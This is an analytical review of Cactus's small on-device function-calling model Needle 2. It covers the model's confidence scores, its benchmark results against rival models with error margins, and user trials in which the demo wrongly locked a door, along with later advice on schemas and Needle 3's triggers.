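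Cactus tested the probe for Gemma 4 E2B on 12 benchmarks that it hadn't used in training. It measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe averaged 0.814, compared with 0.549 for token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

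These figures don't measure calibration. If every right answer scored 0.3 and every wrong one 0.2, the AUROC would be a perfect 1, but an app with a threshold of 0.7 would reject everything. The results do support using a learned head in Needle 2, because the probe did better than token entropy on all 12 benchmarks. They also cast some doubt on the other half of the score, decoding probability, because it is closely related to entropy. That doubt is smaller for text, where entropy reached 0.65 to 0.73 and the probe 0.77 to 0.89.

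Hybrid also gives some idea of how many requests an app might have to send to the cloud. To match Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma had to hand over 15–35% of queries on most of the benchmarks for which Cactus gives a share, and 45–55% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The share for Needle could be lower, since commands to a lamp are much easier than exam questions, but Cactus hasn't measured it.

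The probe worked worst where the model was least accurate. When Cactus compressed Gemma to 4 bits, Gemma's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell to 28% and the probe did little better than chance. A 45-million-parameter model could have the same problem with unfamiliar requests, the ones it most needs to pass on.

A developer can work around the lack of data by testing the score on real requests. In the discussion of Hybrid, the commenter dmrivers suggested conformal prediction, which uses a set of checked answers to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. The guarantee holds only if later requests resemble the ones in the set. Testing the score doesn't help after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning doesn't train the learned head. According to turnercore, a fine-tuned copy of Needle 2 returns no score.

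### Calls that depend on earlier results

A request such as "dim the bedroom and lock the front door" needs two calls, but neither depends on the other, so the model can write both in one list. "Tell Ana I'm running late" is different if the messaging function requires a contact ID. The model has to look up the ID before it can write the message call:

1. The model calls `search_for_contact` with the name "Ana".
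2. The app runs the search and sends the result, including the ID, back to the model as the next input.
3. The model calls `send_instant_message` with that ID and the text.
4. The app sends the message and returns the result. The model can then call another function or finish with a short answer in plain text.

Cactus's Python package can run this loop automatically. A developer who writes the loop by hand needs to check the response's "type" field to see whether the model has finished, because the final text answer has an empty list of calls, just as a refusal does. The field is "respond" for a text answer and "call" for a call.

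If each step is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of three steps is right only 73% of the time. When the commenter skavi asked whether later calls can use earlier results, HenryNdubuaku said that Needle 2 can do this but recommended fine-tuning for better results in production. For Hybrid, HenryNdubuaku also advised handing the larger model a whole task instead of a single step.

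Results also take up space in the model's 256-token window. If the contact search returns twenty people with their addresses, the original request may no longer be in the window when the model writes the message. The function should therefore return only what the next step needs, such as a name and an ID.

### Extracting records from text

Structured extraction uses the same steps, except that the record is the only function and the text takes the place of the request. In Cactus's receipt example, the schema has a merchant, a total, a currency and a list of line items, of which only the first two are required. The text is "GreenMart receipt: oat milk 3.50, total 7.75 paid by visa", and the model returns this call:

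`{"name": "receipt", "arguments": {"merchant": "GreenMart", "total": 7.75}}`

The grammar ensures that the total is a number, but the model has to choose 7.75 over 3.50. The model leaves out the currency, which the text doesn't mention. It also leaves out the line items, although the text mentions oat milk, so a missing field doesn't prove that the information was missing from the text. The schema may be the cause, because it defines each line item only as an object and names no fields for the model to fill in.

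Other tasks need only a different schema. A field with a fixed list of values, such as "positive" and "negative", turns the model into a classifier. If that field is required, the grammar forces the model to pick a value even when none fits, so the list often needs an option such as "other" or "unclear". An array field collects several items in one call.

An app that extracts records should be prepared for an empty result, even if it declares only one function. Cactus says that the grammar then allows exactly one call, to that function. Taken literally, this means a model given only a receipt-extraction function could not refuse and would have to extract a receipt even from a poem. But when the commenter hathym declared only an addition function and asked for 1 + 1, the model wrote in its reasoning that no maths tool was available and apparently made no call.

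### Facts about the situation

Some requests depend on information that isn't in the text. An app can supply it at the start of a session as a line of system facts:

`date: 2026-07-21 Tue 14:30; locale: en-US; device: phone; battery: 62%`

The model also recognises facts about the network, the location and the user, as well as a name for the assistant. With the date above, it can turn "tomorrow at 7" into a time on Wednesday, July 22, though the choice between morning and evening is still a guess. Without a date, it is supposed to copy "tomorrow at 7" into the call unchanged for the app to interpret.

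This can conflict with the grammar. If the schema requires a formatted date, the grammar doesn't permit "tomorrow at 7", and a model without the current date can only invent a date or refuse, unless the field is optional. The developer should either supply the current date or declare the field as ordinary text. A supplied date can become outdated, because the engine keeps the facts from the start of the session. An app that leaves a session open overnight would need to start a new one, or "tomorrow" will mean the wrong day.

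Cactus says that instructions in the system line don't change how the model behaves, so a rule like "ask before unlocking a door" has to be enforced in the app's own code.

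## The developer's benchmarks

Cactus ran Needle 2 on five public tests to measure how often its calls are right, and compared it with three larger models. Needle 2 came first on the two tests with long lists of functions. It did not come first on either of the two tests built around phone functions, and it came last on the most general test.

### Five tests and one scoring rule

Each row of a test has a request, a list of functions and an answer key with the expected calls. In Mobile Actions, a dataset from Google, every row has the same seven functions. According to Google's *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions*, they turn the flashlight on, turn it off, create a contact, send an email, show a place on a map, open the Wi-Fi settings and create a calendar event. Each row also gives the current date and time.

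In one row, the date is Saturday, September 21, 2024. The user wants to save Anya Petrova as a contact and, "simultaneously", to schedule an event called "Project Review Kickoff" for Monday at 11:30 AM. The key has a `create_contact` call with the name, phone number and email address, followed by a `create_calendar_event` call for `2024-09-23T11:30:00`.

Cactus scores answers by ordered strict exact match. A model passes a row only if the function names, the order of the calls and every argument value match the key. Suppose the key adds a contact and then creates an event. A model that schedules the event for the wrong day fails the row, and that is a real mistake. But a model that makes both calls correctly and creates the event first also fails, although the phone would end up with the same contact and event. The scores therefore somewhat understate how often an app would do what the user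 wanted.

*DroidCall* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of phone functions. It defines 24 functions based on Android's "intents", the messages one app sends to request an action from another. They include setting alarms, making calls, searching the web and opening the camera. GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the requests and the answers. Software then removed malformed rows and requests that were too similar to earlier ones, but these filters can't detect wrong answers. Cactus used 200 rows.

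Seal-Tools has longer lists of functions, and most of its requests need several calls. Its in-domain test has 700 rows, and its out-of-domain test has 654 rows with functions from subject areas that don't appear in the training rows.

The fifth test is the single-turn part of version 4 of the BFCL leaderboard. Its 3,641 rows include general programming interfaces in Python, Java and JavaScript, and Cactus scored them with BFCL's own software. Some rows have no suitable function, and the model passes them by making no call. BFCL appears to be the only one of the five tests with such rows, and so the only one that measures refusals.

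### The three rivals

Liquid AI released LFM2.5-230M in June 2026 and recommends it for tool use and data extraction. It's a strong rival for its size. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-230M* reports a score of 43.26 on version 3 of BFCL, ahead of Qwen3.5-0.8B (35.08) and Gemma 3 1B (16.61), which have about three and four times as many parameters. Cactus had compared the first Needle with the 350-million-parameter version, which scores only 44.11, so switching to the smaller model for Needle 2 made little difference.

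FunctionGemma is a version of Gemma 3 270M that Google trained to call functions. In *FunctionGemma*, Google presents the model as a base for further training, so a test of the untuned model doesn't reflect its intended use. The same is partly true of Needle 2, since Cactus also recommends fine-tuning.

The third rival is Apple's on-device model, with about 3 billion parameters. Cactus gives results for it on only two of the tests.

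### Results and sampling error

The table shows the percentage of rows that each model got right. For BFCL, it shows the average over 13 categories.

| Test | Rows | Needle 2 | FunctionGemma | LFM2.5-230M | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile Actions | 961 | 63.7 | 64.0 | 69.1 | 57.6 |
| DroidCall | 200 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 11.0 | – |
| Seal-Tools, in-domain | 700 | 32.6 | 16.3 | 26.9 | – |
| Seal-Tools, out-of-domain | 654 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 17.0 | – |
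| BFCL v4, single-turn | 3,641 | 42.6 | 46.1 | 60.8 | 61.7 |

Needle 2's BFCL score is the one given by gmagazine, which reposted an article by the news site MarkTechPost about the launch.

Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance. A test is a sample of possible requests, and a different sample would give slightly different scores. The standard error of a score p on n rows is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

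For Needle 2 on DroidCall, p is 0.17 and n is 200, which gives 0.027, or 2.7 points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that. A gap between two models has a wider margin, because both scores are uncertain:

| Test | Needle 2's lead over LFM2.5 | Needle 2's lead over FunctionGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile Actions | −5.4 ± 4.2 | −0.3 ± 4.3 |
| DroidCall | +6.0 ± 6.8 | −0.5 ± 7.4 |
| Seal-Tools, in-domain | +5.7 ± 4.8 | +16.3 ± 4.4 |
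| Seal-Tools, out-of-domain | +11.7 ± 4.5 | +13.1 ± 4.4 |

FunctionGemma effectively ties on DroidCall, where its half-point lead is one row (35 right answers against 34), and on Mobile Actions, where it leads by three rows. Needle 2's out-of-domain leads are far too large to be due to chance, but its in-domain lead over LFM2.5 and its deficit on Mobile Actions are only a little larger than their margins of error.

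The margins are probably too wide, because this calculation treats the models as if they had answered different rows. They answered the same ones, and a row that is hard for one model is often hard for another. A tighter estimate would need each model's result on every row.

### Choosing functions and filling in values

Cactus also reports a "name accuracy", presumably the share of rows on which the model chose all the right functions. Needle 2 has the highest on Mobile Actions, at 98.3%, compared with 94.2% for Apple's model, 93.0% for LFM2.5 and 87.3% for FunctionGemma. Nearly all of Needle 2's mistakes are therefore in the arguments or the order of the calls. When it chose the right functions, it got the whole row right 65% of the time, versus 74% for LFM2.5 and 73% for FunctionGemma.

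This doesn't quite fit the idea behind Needle, which is that filling in arguments is mostly copying words from the request. Mobile Actions often requires more than copying. To turn "Monday at 11:30" into `2024-09-23T11:30:00`, the model has to count forward from the current date and write the result in a fixed format. Cactus doesn't break the errors down by type, so dates are only a likely cause.

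The Seal-Tools results follow the same pattern. On the out-of-domain rows, Needle 2 chose the right functions 58.7% of the time, compared with 35.0% for LFM2.5. Once they had the right functions, both models got the whole row right about half the time, so Needle 2's lead comes from choosing functions rather than filling in their arguments.

The retrieval head may account for some of that lead. Cactus left it on for all the tests, so Needle 2 read at most five functions per request, and Cactus mentions no comparable filter for the rivals. On Mobile Actions, filtering can only hurt, because the engine has to hide two of the seven functions each time. It rarely hid one that the request needed, since name accuracy was 98.3%. Filtering probably helps a great deal on the long lists in Seal-Tools. Testing with retrieval makes sense because Cactus ships it with the model, but a developer could also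 add a retrieval step to LFM2.5. Cactus reports no tests of Needle 2 without retrieval or of a rival with it.

On DroidCall, Needle 2 returned no call for more than half the rows and LFM2.5 returned none for 77.5%, although each row appears to require at least one. When LFM2.5 did make a call, it was entirely right on 22 of 45 rows, compared with 34 of 95 for Needle 2. Cactus doesn't explain the missing calls, but all four models made calls on at least 95% of Mobile Actions rows, so the cause was DroidCall's functions or the way Cactus presented them.

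Xie, Zhang and colleagues got much higher scores on DroidCall from larger models. GPT-4o reached 77% and Gemma2-2B 59%, both without fine-tuning. Llama3.2-1B scored 31.5%, or 60.5% when the prompt included worked examples. That 29-point gain suggests that DroidCall scores depend heavily on the setup, so an untuned Needle 2 may be able to score higher than 17%.

### Requests that need several calls

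Accuracy falls quickly as the number of calls rises. Cactus gives row counts only for DroidCall, but the others follow from the percentages.

| Test | Calls needed | Rows | Needle 2 | LFM2.5-230M | FunctionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile Actions | 1 | about 640 | 71.3 | 76.1 | 73.0 |
| | 2 | about 320 | 48.4 | 55.0 | 46.2 |
| DroidCall | 1 | 154 | 22.1 | 14.3 | 22.7 |
| | 2 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
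| Seal-Tools, in-domain | 1 | 200 | 63.0 | 54.5 | 47.0 |
| | 2–3 | 404 | 21.8 | 17.1 | 4.5 |
| | 4 or more | 96 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| Seal-Tools, out-of-domain | 1 | 94 | 56.4 | 42.6 | 50.0 |
| | 2–3 | 417 | 27.1 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| | 4 or more | 143 | 15.4 | 9.8 | 6.3 |

Much of the decline occurs because one wrong call fails the whole row. If Needle 2 gets a single call right 71.3% of the time and errors are independent, it should get two calls right 51% of the time, close to the 48.4% measured on Mobile Actions. On the in-domain rows of Seal-Tools, the same calculation predicts 40% for two calls and 25% for three, slightly better than the 21.8% Cactus measured. FunctionGemma does much worse on those rows than this calculation predicts, so Needle 2 handles combined requests comparatively well, though it still fails about half of the two-call requests on Mobile Actions.

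All three models failed every DroidCall row that needs two calls. Their totals show that they also failed the 22 rows missing from the table, which presumably need three or more calls.

Needle 2 scores lower on Seal-Tools out-of-domain (28.7) than in-domain (32.6) because fewer of the out-of-domain rows need a single call (14%, compared with 29%). If the out-of-domain test had the same mix as the in-domain one, Needle 2 would score about 34 on it. LFM2.5 would score about 21, still well below its in-domain 26.9. So Needle 2 loses nothing on the subject areas that the dataset holds back, which is good evidence that it can use functions it hasn't seen before.

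### The loss on BFCL

On BFCL, Needle 2 trails LFM2.5 by 18 points and Apple's model by 19. Cactus attributes this to Needle 2's training data, which contains no general or enterprise programming interfaces. It says the gap is concentrated in Java, JavaScript and the "parallel" categories, where a request needs several calls at once. On simple Python functions, Needle 2 came within a point of FunctionGemma's 62.3.

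The explanation is convincing for Java and JavaScript, whose conventions a smart-home app would rarely use. It is less reassuring for parallel calls, which in BFCL often repeat one function with different arguments. A request to turn on the lights in the kitchen and the bedroom, for example, needs this kind of call. Such requests are ordinary in a smart home, so if Needle 2's training data really lacks them, the model has a gap in its main area of use.

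Cactus calculates the overall score by averaging the 13 categories without regard to their size, and six of them are Java, JavaScript or parallel categories. Some categories are tiny. For example, the three rivals scored 68.8, 81.2 and 100 on the rows that test whether a model makes a call when it should, which fits a category of only 16 rows. The three smallest categories alone give the gap between Needle 2 and FunctionGemma a margin of error of almost 4 points, so chance could explain FunctionGemma's 3.5-point lead, but not the gaps with LFM2.5 and Apple's model.

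Apple's model has the highest overall score on BFCL, but when no function fitted the request, it correctly refrained from calling one only 28.3% of the time, compared with 77.7% for LFM2.5 and 72.1% for FunctionGemma. Refusals need a separate test because a model can score well overall and still make so many unwanted calls that it would be a poor choice for controlling a front door.

The single-turn rows are also the easier part of BFCL. *Toolcall-2B*, the model card for a newer tool-calling model with 2 billion parameters, reports that the model's base, Qwen3.5-2B, scores 60 and 71 on the two groups of single-turn rows but 18 on conversations with several turns. This explains why Liquid AI reports only 21.03 for LFM2.5-230M on all of BFCL v4, while Cactus reports 60.8 on the single-turn part. Cactus advertises that Needle 2 can use the result of one call in the next, but none of its five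 tests measures this.

### How even the comparison is

Cactus says the comparison is uneven in two ways. The first is that Needle 2 runs at a precision of about 2 bits per weight, while Cactus ran LFM2.5 and FunctionGemma at 16. It says this favours those two models, because ordinary compression to 2 bits would severely degrade their performance.

This is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that 2-bit training doesn't reduce Needle 2's accuracy. If the claim is true, Needle 2 would score no better at 16 bits. The difference in precision does affect size, but even at 2 bits, LFM2.5's 230 million parameters would take up 58 MB, about four times the size of Needle 2's whole file. In practice, a developer would be more likely to use 4 or 8 bits. Unsloth's *functiongemma-270m-it*, a copy of Google's model card, lists a fine-tuned 8-bit FunctionGemma at 288 MB, with a peak memory use of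 551 MB on a phone. None of the rivals is an alternative on a device with 32 MB of memory.

Cactus also says Apple's model runs at 16 bits, which is doubtful. Three billion parameters at 16 bits would take 6 GB, most of the memory in many phones, so the version Apple ships is probably compressed too.

The second difference is scope. Cactus trained Needle 2 only for tool calling and extraction. It says the rivals are all general models that also have to chat and write prose, and acknowledges that this favours Needle 2. This is true of LFM2.5 and Apple's model, but not of FunctionGemma. According to Unsloth's copy of the model card, Google trained FunctionGemma specifically for function calling and doesn't intend it for direct dialogue. Cactus also calls it a model "trained for exactly this task" in its remarks on BFCL. Needle 2's clear leads over FunctionGemma on Seal-Tools are therefore more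 impressive than Cactus's caveat implies.

The choice of tests is reasonably fair. Cactus included BFCL, where its model comes last, and published the breakdowns that show the model's weaknesses. But both phone tests cover only part of what Cactus trained Needle 2 to do. None of the five tests covers smart homes, wearables, televisions or cars, and none measures extraction, one of the three uses in the model's one-line description.

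Cactus says Needle 2 "trades wins" with these models. If we count only gaps larger than their margins, Needle 2 beats LFM2.5 on both Seal-Tools tests and loses to it on Mobile Actions and BFCL. It beats FunctionGemma on both Seal-Tools tests, with no clear difference on the others. It beats Apple's model on Mobile Actions and loses to it on BFCL. "Trades wins" is a fair summary, and more careful than Cactus's claim in May that the first Needle "beats" four larger models. However, all of Needle 2's clear wins over LFM2.5 and FunctionGemma come from one dataset, Seal-Tools. LFM2.5 is probably more accurate on Mobile Actions, the test that best matches Needle 2's purpose.

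### Checks from outside the company

No outsider seems to have published results from rerunning these tests on Needle 2. The closest thing is a trial by THOX, which tried the untuned model on 12 requests for THOX's own devices. The model chose the right function for 10 of them, counting two correct refusals, and got 7 (58%) entirely right. That is close to its score on Mobile Actions, but with only 12 requests the true rate could be from about 30% to 80%.

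The rivals' published scores help show whether Cactus tested them properly. For FunctionGemma, Google reports 63.5 on BFCL rows that offer several functions, 39 on parallel calls and 73.7 on rows where no function fits. Cactus measured 60.0, 36.5 and 72.1. The only large difference is in the category that appears to have 16 rows.

Google DeepMind, which made FunctionGemma, reports that the untuned model scores 58% on Mobile Actions, but it scored 64.0% in Cactus's run. The prompts or the scoring must have differed. This 6-point difference is larger than any gap between Needle 2, LFM2.5 and FunctionGemma on the test, so the order of the three could change under another setup.

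The developer nikshepsvn ran the five tests on Thimble, a rival model with 48 million parameters, and copied Needle 2's scores from Cactus. Thimble was trained on about a billion tokens, compared with 153 billion for Needle 2.

| Test | Thimble | Needle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile Actions | 86.3 | 63.7 |
| DroidCall | 52.5 | 17.0 |
| Seal-Tools, in-domain | 33.1 | 32.6 |
| Seal-Tools, out-of-domain | 28.1 | 28.7 |
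| BFCL v4, single-turn | 23.5 | 42.6 |

Thimble's training data covered the functions in the first three tests, though not the test rows, and included the 8,693 public training rows of Mobile Actions. This explains its large leads on the first two tests. On functions that were not in its training data, Thimble is level with Needle 2 on Seal-Tools and far behind on BFCL. Needle 2 is better than Thimble for an app whose functions are new to the model.

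Cactus has not disclosed what Needle 2 was trained on, but the data probably did not include the Mobile Actions training rows or close copies of them. FunctionGemma reaches 85% on Mobile Actions after fine-tuning on those rows, about the same as Thimble. Needle 2 would probably have scored well above 63.7 if Cactus had used them too.

While building Thimble, nikshepsvn found flaws in two of the tests. The script that splits DroidCall into training and test rows shuffles them differently each time it runs, so nobody can recreate the 200 rows Cactus used, and Thimble's DroidCall score comes from a different selection. The Seal-Tools answer key is noisy. *Thimble*, the model's shorter card, reports that the key follows no consistent convention for the type of numeric values in 74% of parameters. Of 193 wrong calls nikshepsvn examined from an earlier version of the model, about 29 were impossible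 to get right because of errors in the key. Another 66 differed from the key only by including one optional argument that the request hadn't mentioned.

This noise helps explain why scores on Seal-Tools are so low. Wizwand's *Multi-tool calling on SEAL-Tools* (2026), a page that collects published results, lists 28.8 for GPT-5 and 23.0 for GPT-4o in the strictest of its three columns, although both chose the right tools more than 80% of the time. On rows with several calls, Needle 2 got 20% right in-domain and 24% out-of-domain. The rows and scoring may differ, so these results don't show that Needle 2 matches GPT-4o, but they do suggest that no model can get a perfect score. Scores with partial credit are much higher, ranging from about 75 to 95 for models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in Wizwand's *Function Calling on Seal-Tools* (2026).

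### Needle 3 and other newer models

Cactus claims that Needle 3 beats models 10 times its size on mobile tool calls and matches models two to three times its size on extraction. A chart compares untuned results for versions with 4, 8, 16 and 20 layers with those of 16-bit rivals and DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large model that Cactus accessed through the cloud. The launch page has no table of scores like the one for Needle 2, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The "10 times" claim is also ambiguous, because it could refer to models with 290 million parameters or 1.2 billion, depending on the version of Needle 3.

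Cactus also changed its DroidCall test. When it compared Needle 3 before and after fine-tuning, it forced the model to make a call for every row. This prevents empty answers, which made Needle 2 fail more than half the rows. The two models' DroidCall scores are therefore not comparable, and a forced test can't show whether Needle 3 has become less likely to refuse a request it could handle.

Most other new tool-calling models are much larger. Toolcall-2B scores 83 on one group of BFCL's single-turn rows and 74 on the other. Liquid AI's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* describes an August 2026 model for long tasks that runs in just under 2.5 GB of memory, almost 90 times what a session of Needle 2 uses. Thimble is the only one of these newer models with about as many parameters as Needle 2, but its smallest working version is a 48 MB file, and nikshepsvn says a 2-bit version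 would require retraining.

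## Trials by users and use in products

The Needle 2 launch page had a demo that ran the model in the browser, with functions for lights, a thermostat and a door lock. Commenters in HenryNdubuaku's launch thread on Hacker News tried their own requests and posted the results, most of which were wrong.

### What commenters typed

The table lists ten calls in order of confidence score, followed by two refusals.

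| Request | Result | Confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Make it a little warmer in here" | Thermostat to 65, mode "cool" | 0 | No |
| "make it as dark as possible" | Living room thermostat to 72, mode "cool" | 0 | No |
| "HN" | Lock the front door | 0 | No |
| "do not lock the door" | Lock the front door | 0 | No |
| "set lights on" | Bedroom lights on | 0 | Plausible, but the room is a guess |
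| "turn on the tv" | Lock a door called "tv" | 0.02 | No |
| Living room to 70 degrees Fahrenheit | 70, mode "heat" | 0.45 | Yes, though nobody asked for a mode |
| Living room to 70 degrees Celsius | 70, mode "cool" | 0.60 | No, the schema specified Fahrenheit |
| "The way you talk really makes me appreciate silence" | Classified as "positive" | 0.82 | No |
| Living room to 70 degrees | 70 | 0.85 | Yes |
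| Phone the cable company | No call | 0.41 | Yes |
| "Unlock my doors" | No call | 0.95 | Probably |

The stray inputs "HN", "Potato" and "I'm hungover" all made the model lock the door, when each should have produced an empty list of calls. Its confidence was 0 for the last two, and its reasoning for "I'm hungover" was that "hungover" implies a security door. The model also locked the door when told "Do not lock the door", which is more worrying because people do say such things at home.

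Needle 2 was apparently right to refuse the request "Unlock my doors", which the commenter dvratil posted as a failure. The lock calls in the thread contain only the name of a door, so the function seems able to lock doors but not unlock them. The model's reasoning was still contradictory, with one statement that no locking function existed and a later one that `lock_door` could both lock and unlock.

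Everyday wording caused errors even when the right function was available. CarpeNecopinus asked the model to make the living room dark, and it turned the lights on without setting a brightness. For "Lock out the vacuum salesman at the front door", it tried to lock a door called "front door vacuum salesman". When Robin_Message asked it to turn the bedroom lights down low, the call set them to 30% and also switched them off.

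Some requests, such as making the house "a little warmer", had no right answer because the demo's thermostat function takes an absolute temperature and the model had no current reading. The model guessed when it should have refused. ComputerGuru then told it that the house was at 58 degrees and the user wanted it 8.5 degrees warmer, but the model chose 8.5 instead of 66.5. Roman Shemet of Cactus replied to a similar complaint that models of this size can't reason well about relative values, and suggested a function that changes the temperature by a given amount.

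Commenters described successes in less detail. silentbob7 gave the demo commands in German and praised how precisely it used the three functions, but added that "confidence suffers". A developer who sets the confidence threshold using English requests would therefore send more German ones to the cloud. HenryNdubuaku said the model supports seven languages, including "Latin". He probably meant Spanish, which is one of the seven languages supported by Whistle, the company's transcriber. yoavm could imagine running the model with Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling a smart home, and said the demo did "a pretty good job" of tool calling.

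These posts can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody recorded how many requests they tried, and people are much more likely to post about a door that locked in reply to "potato" than about a lamp that came on when asked. Many commenters were also trying to break the demo, and some had changed its functions. The posts do establish that the door-locking error exists, because several people triggered it independently.

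### Which errors a threshold would have stopped

The score worked well for catching nonsense at the low end of its scale. Any threshold above 0.02 would have stopped the first six calls in the table, five of which were wrong. Stopping the other, "set lights on", would at worst have led to a question about which room the user meant, which is reasonable because the request didn't name one.

The scores were unreliable at higher values. With a threshold of 0.5, an app would have carried out the wrong Celsius call and held back the right Fahrenheit one. No threshold can accept the right call and block the wrong one, because the wrong call has the higher score. A threshold of 0.7 would block both, but would still accept the "positive" label for the sarcastic remark about silence. Blocking that too would require a threshold above 0.82, just below the score of the plainest temperature request in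 the table.

In the thread, HenryNdubuaku answered the "HN" example by saying "the model knows when its wrong". A commenter named tough said it was a big claim to be confident that the confidence is right. Cactus later tested the confidence score, and Shemet reported the results in *How to Design Tool Environments for Needle 2*. Across 6,120 runs in six settings (smart home control, customer support, field service, email, meetings and expense approval), confidence "did not reliably separate correct and incorrect calls". Some valid calls and some false calls had low scores, and correct refusals had scores at both ends of the range. Shemet told developers to check permissions, values and device state in code, and not to use the score to authorise actions.

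This is the best evidence available on the score, and it comes from the company with the most reason to defend it. It contradicts the model card, where Cactus calls the score calibrated and advises developers to act on any call at or above their threshold. But Shemet gives no error rates by score, so developers still can't tell how unreliable it is. The low-scoring valid calls suggest that a threshold would often hold back good calls. False calls with high scores are more dangerous. Shemet's summary doesn't mention any, but the thread has two above 0.5.

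### Unwanted actions

Some commenters defended the demo, arguing that "HN" isn't a command. evmaki replied that false positives, actions nobody asked for, are worth measuring because users of a spoken or typed interface don't know in advance what it supports and will ask for things it can't do. When jdknezek pointed to the score of 0, evmaki answered that one example was no substitute for figures from a large test set.

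The rate matters because a home assistant hears many things that aren't meant for it. If a device passed the model 100 stray phrases a day from conversations or the television, and 1% of them led to a call above the threshold, the device would act unprompted about once a day. A test with 50 stray phrases would probably miss a 1% rate. BFCL's refusal rows use general programming functions, so they are a poor substitute for a test with household speech.

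planb was willing to accept a less capable system in exchange for predictable failures. If the model handled fewer requests than old-fashioned rules and failed unpredictably on the rest, planb would prefer the old "I did not understand that". HenryNdubuaku asked the thread whether Cactus should hide low-scoring calls behind a similar message. Needle 3 now hides them by default.

### Clearer descriptions and narrower tools

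Cactus also responded to the complaints by advising developers to describe their functions better. The model had failed to use hathym's addition function for 1 + 1, so HenryNdubuaku suggested changing the function's description from "Add two numbers" to "Calculate the sum of two numbers. Use for any arithmetic or math question." That worked for the first request. But when hathym asked "what is 5 + 7?", the model again failed to use the function, although HenryNdubuaku reported that "5 + 7" and "add 5 and 7" both worked. HenryNdubuaku apologised and recommended fine-tuning.

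The new description also encourages the model to use an addition function for multiplication, so a developer who adopted it would replace some wrong refusals with wrong answers. By contrast, Shemet later advised giving each function one job and stating in its description what it is not for. For example, a developer can specify in the description of a refund function that it never ships a replacement.

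Shemet measured how much better schemas help, using test requests held back while the schemas were being adjusted:

| Schemas | Right function | Right arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting | 50.3% | – |
| Precise descriptions | 66.3% | 36.7% |
| Precise descriptions, fixed lists and number ranges | 79% | 63% |

These are large gains for an afternoon spent working on a few lines of text, and they support Cactus's view that many failures come from how developers set up the model. But even with the best schemas, the model chose the wrong function about a fifth of the time. Smart home control and expense approval were among the settings where it did best. It was less reliable at sorting email into broad categories and extracting data from full meeting transcripts. Shemet also warned against relying on it for abstract judgments such as sentiment, and the sarcastic remark in the table is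 an example.

Reordering the list of functions alone changed accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points. Shemet therefore advises developers to test several orders and keep the best. This advice may be hard to follow in an app with more than five functions, because the engine picks five of them for each request.

Catch-all functions such as `handle_request` sometimes led Needle 2 to take an unrelated action when it would otherwise have correctly refused. The model also handled conditional requests poorly. When asked to check a pump and restart it if it is offline, it may issue both calls at once, so the app has to hold back the restart until the check returns a result.

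### Fixed patterns

yorwba wasn't the only commenter to suggest regular expressions instead. "14MB can fit a lot of regexes for fixed sentences", wrote pornel, who thought a language model was worth having only if it was more flexible than Siri. On the other side, a022311 saw Needle as a middle way between hand-written rules and a full-sized model, which is slow and costly for every small command.

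Home Assistant can already handle many commands with patterns, using sentence templates that volunteers have written in a growing number of languages. The templates cover commands such as "turn on kitchen lights" and, if the user has set up an area called "bedroom", "turn off lights in the bedroom". Users can also add sentences that start an automation. According to *Google Gemini*, Home Assistant's instructions for connecting Google's model, the software checks those sentences first and never sends the model a request that matches one.

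Language models then handle the remaining commands. In Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025), the built-in assistant carries out "Add milk to my shopping list" by itself and passes its recent commands to a larger AI agent. If the user then says only "Add rice", the agent can work out that rice belongs on the same list.

This division of labour is awkward for Needle 2. CarpeNecopinus found that it could handle "Lock door X" and "Turn on light X" but made mistakes on looser wording. Patterns can already handle the first kind of request, and the second is the reason to use a language model. That leaves Needle 2 with requests that are too varied for templates but still simple enough for a model with 45 million parameters. Messages and reminders are good candidates because their content can be anything. So are new products that have no templates yet, since Needle 2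 needs only the schemas.

Nobody in the thread ran the two approaches on the same requests. A fair comparison would have to count wrong actions separately from missed ones, because a user can easily repeat a command that did nothing.

### Triggers and the confidence floor in Needle 3

Needle 3 combines the two methods through triggers, which are patterns a developer can attach to a function. If any trigger matches a request, the model must make a call, and it can choose only among the functions whose triggers matched. The model still fills in the arguments.

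In Cactus's example, the function `control_device` has a trigger that looks for "turn", "switch", "power" or "flip" followed later by "on" or "off". "Turn on the tv" matches it, so an app with this function could no longer respond to that request by locking a door. "Make it a little warmer in here" matches nothing, and a developer would have to anticipate such phrases one by one.

Triggers can also cause errors. A match applies to the whole request, so "switch the fan on and dim the kitchen lights" could produce only a call to `control_device`, and the lights would not be dimmed. Cactus recommends that broad patterns exclude words that belong to other functions, such as "lights" and "doors". Negation is a bigger risk. A trigger that matches "lock" followed by "door" also matches "do not lock the door", and any match forces the model to make a call. The developer has to exclude "not" and "don't"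 in the pattern or catch the mistake afterwards.

Needle 3 applies a confidence floor of 0.1 to requests that match no trigger. With the scores commenters reported for Needle 2, the floor would have withheld the first six calls in the table and let the Celsius call and the sarcasm error through. Triggered calls are exempt from the floor, so an app still has to check their scores before it runs them.

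Apps can handle withheld calls differently. Cactus advises developers to treat an empty result as a refusal, but its sample code asks the user to confirm withheld calls. An app built on that code would respond to "HN" with a prompt to confirm locking the front door. Such prompts are harmless on a phone screen, but they would be irritating if a speaker read one aloud every time it misinterpreted sound from the television.

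Cactus again calls the score calibrated, but the Needle 3 launch page gives no figures for it. The company recommends using the score to decide whether to act, ask or refuse, despite what Shemet found with Needle 2. The score may have improved since then, but developers would have to test that on their own requests.

### Pebble's ring

Cactus called Needle 2 "production-ready" at launch and named one customer, the smartwatch maker Pebble. Pebble sells the Index 01, a ring with a button and a microphone. The wearer holds the button and speaks, then a phone app turns the recording into text and uses a language model to choose an action. In a December 2025 forum discussion, months before the first Needle came out, Pebble (2025) said the app already used Cactus's general-purpose engine for both transcription and choosing the action.

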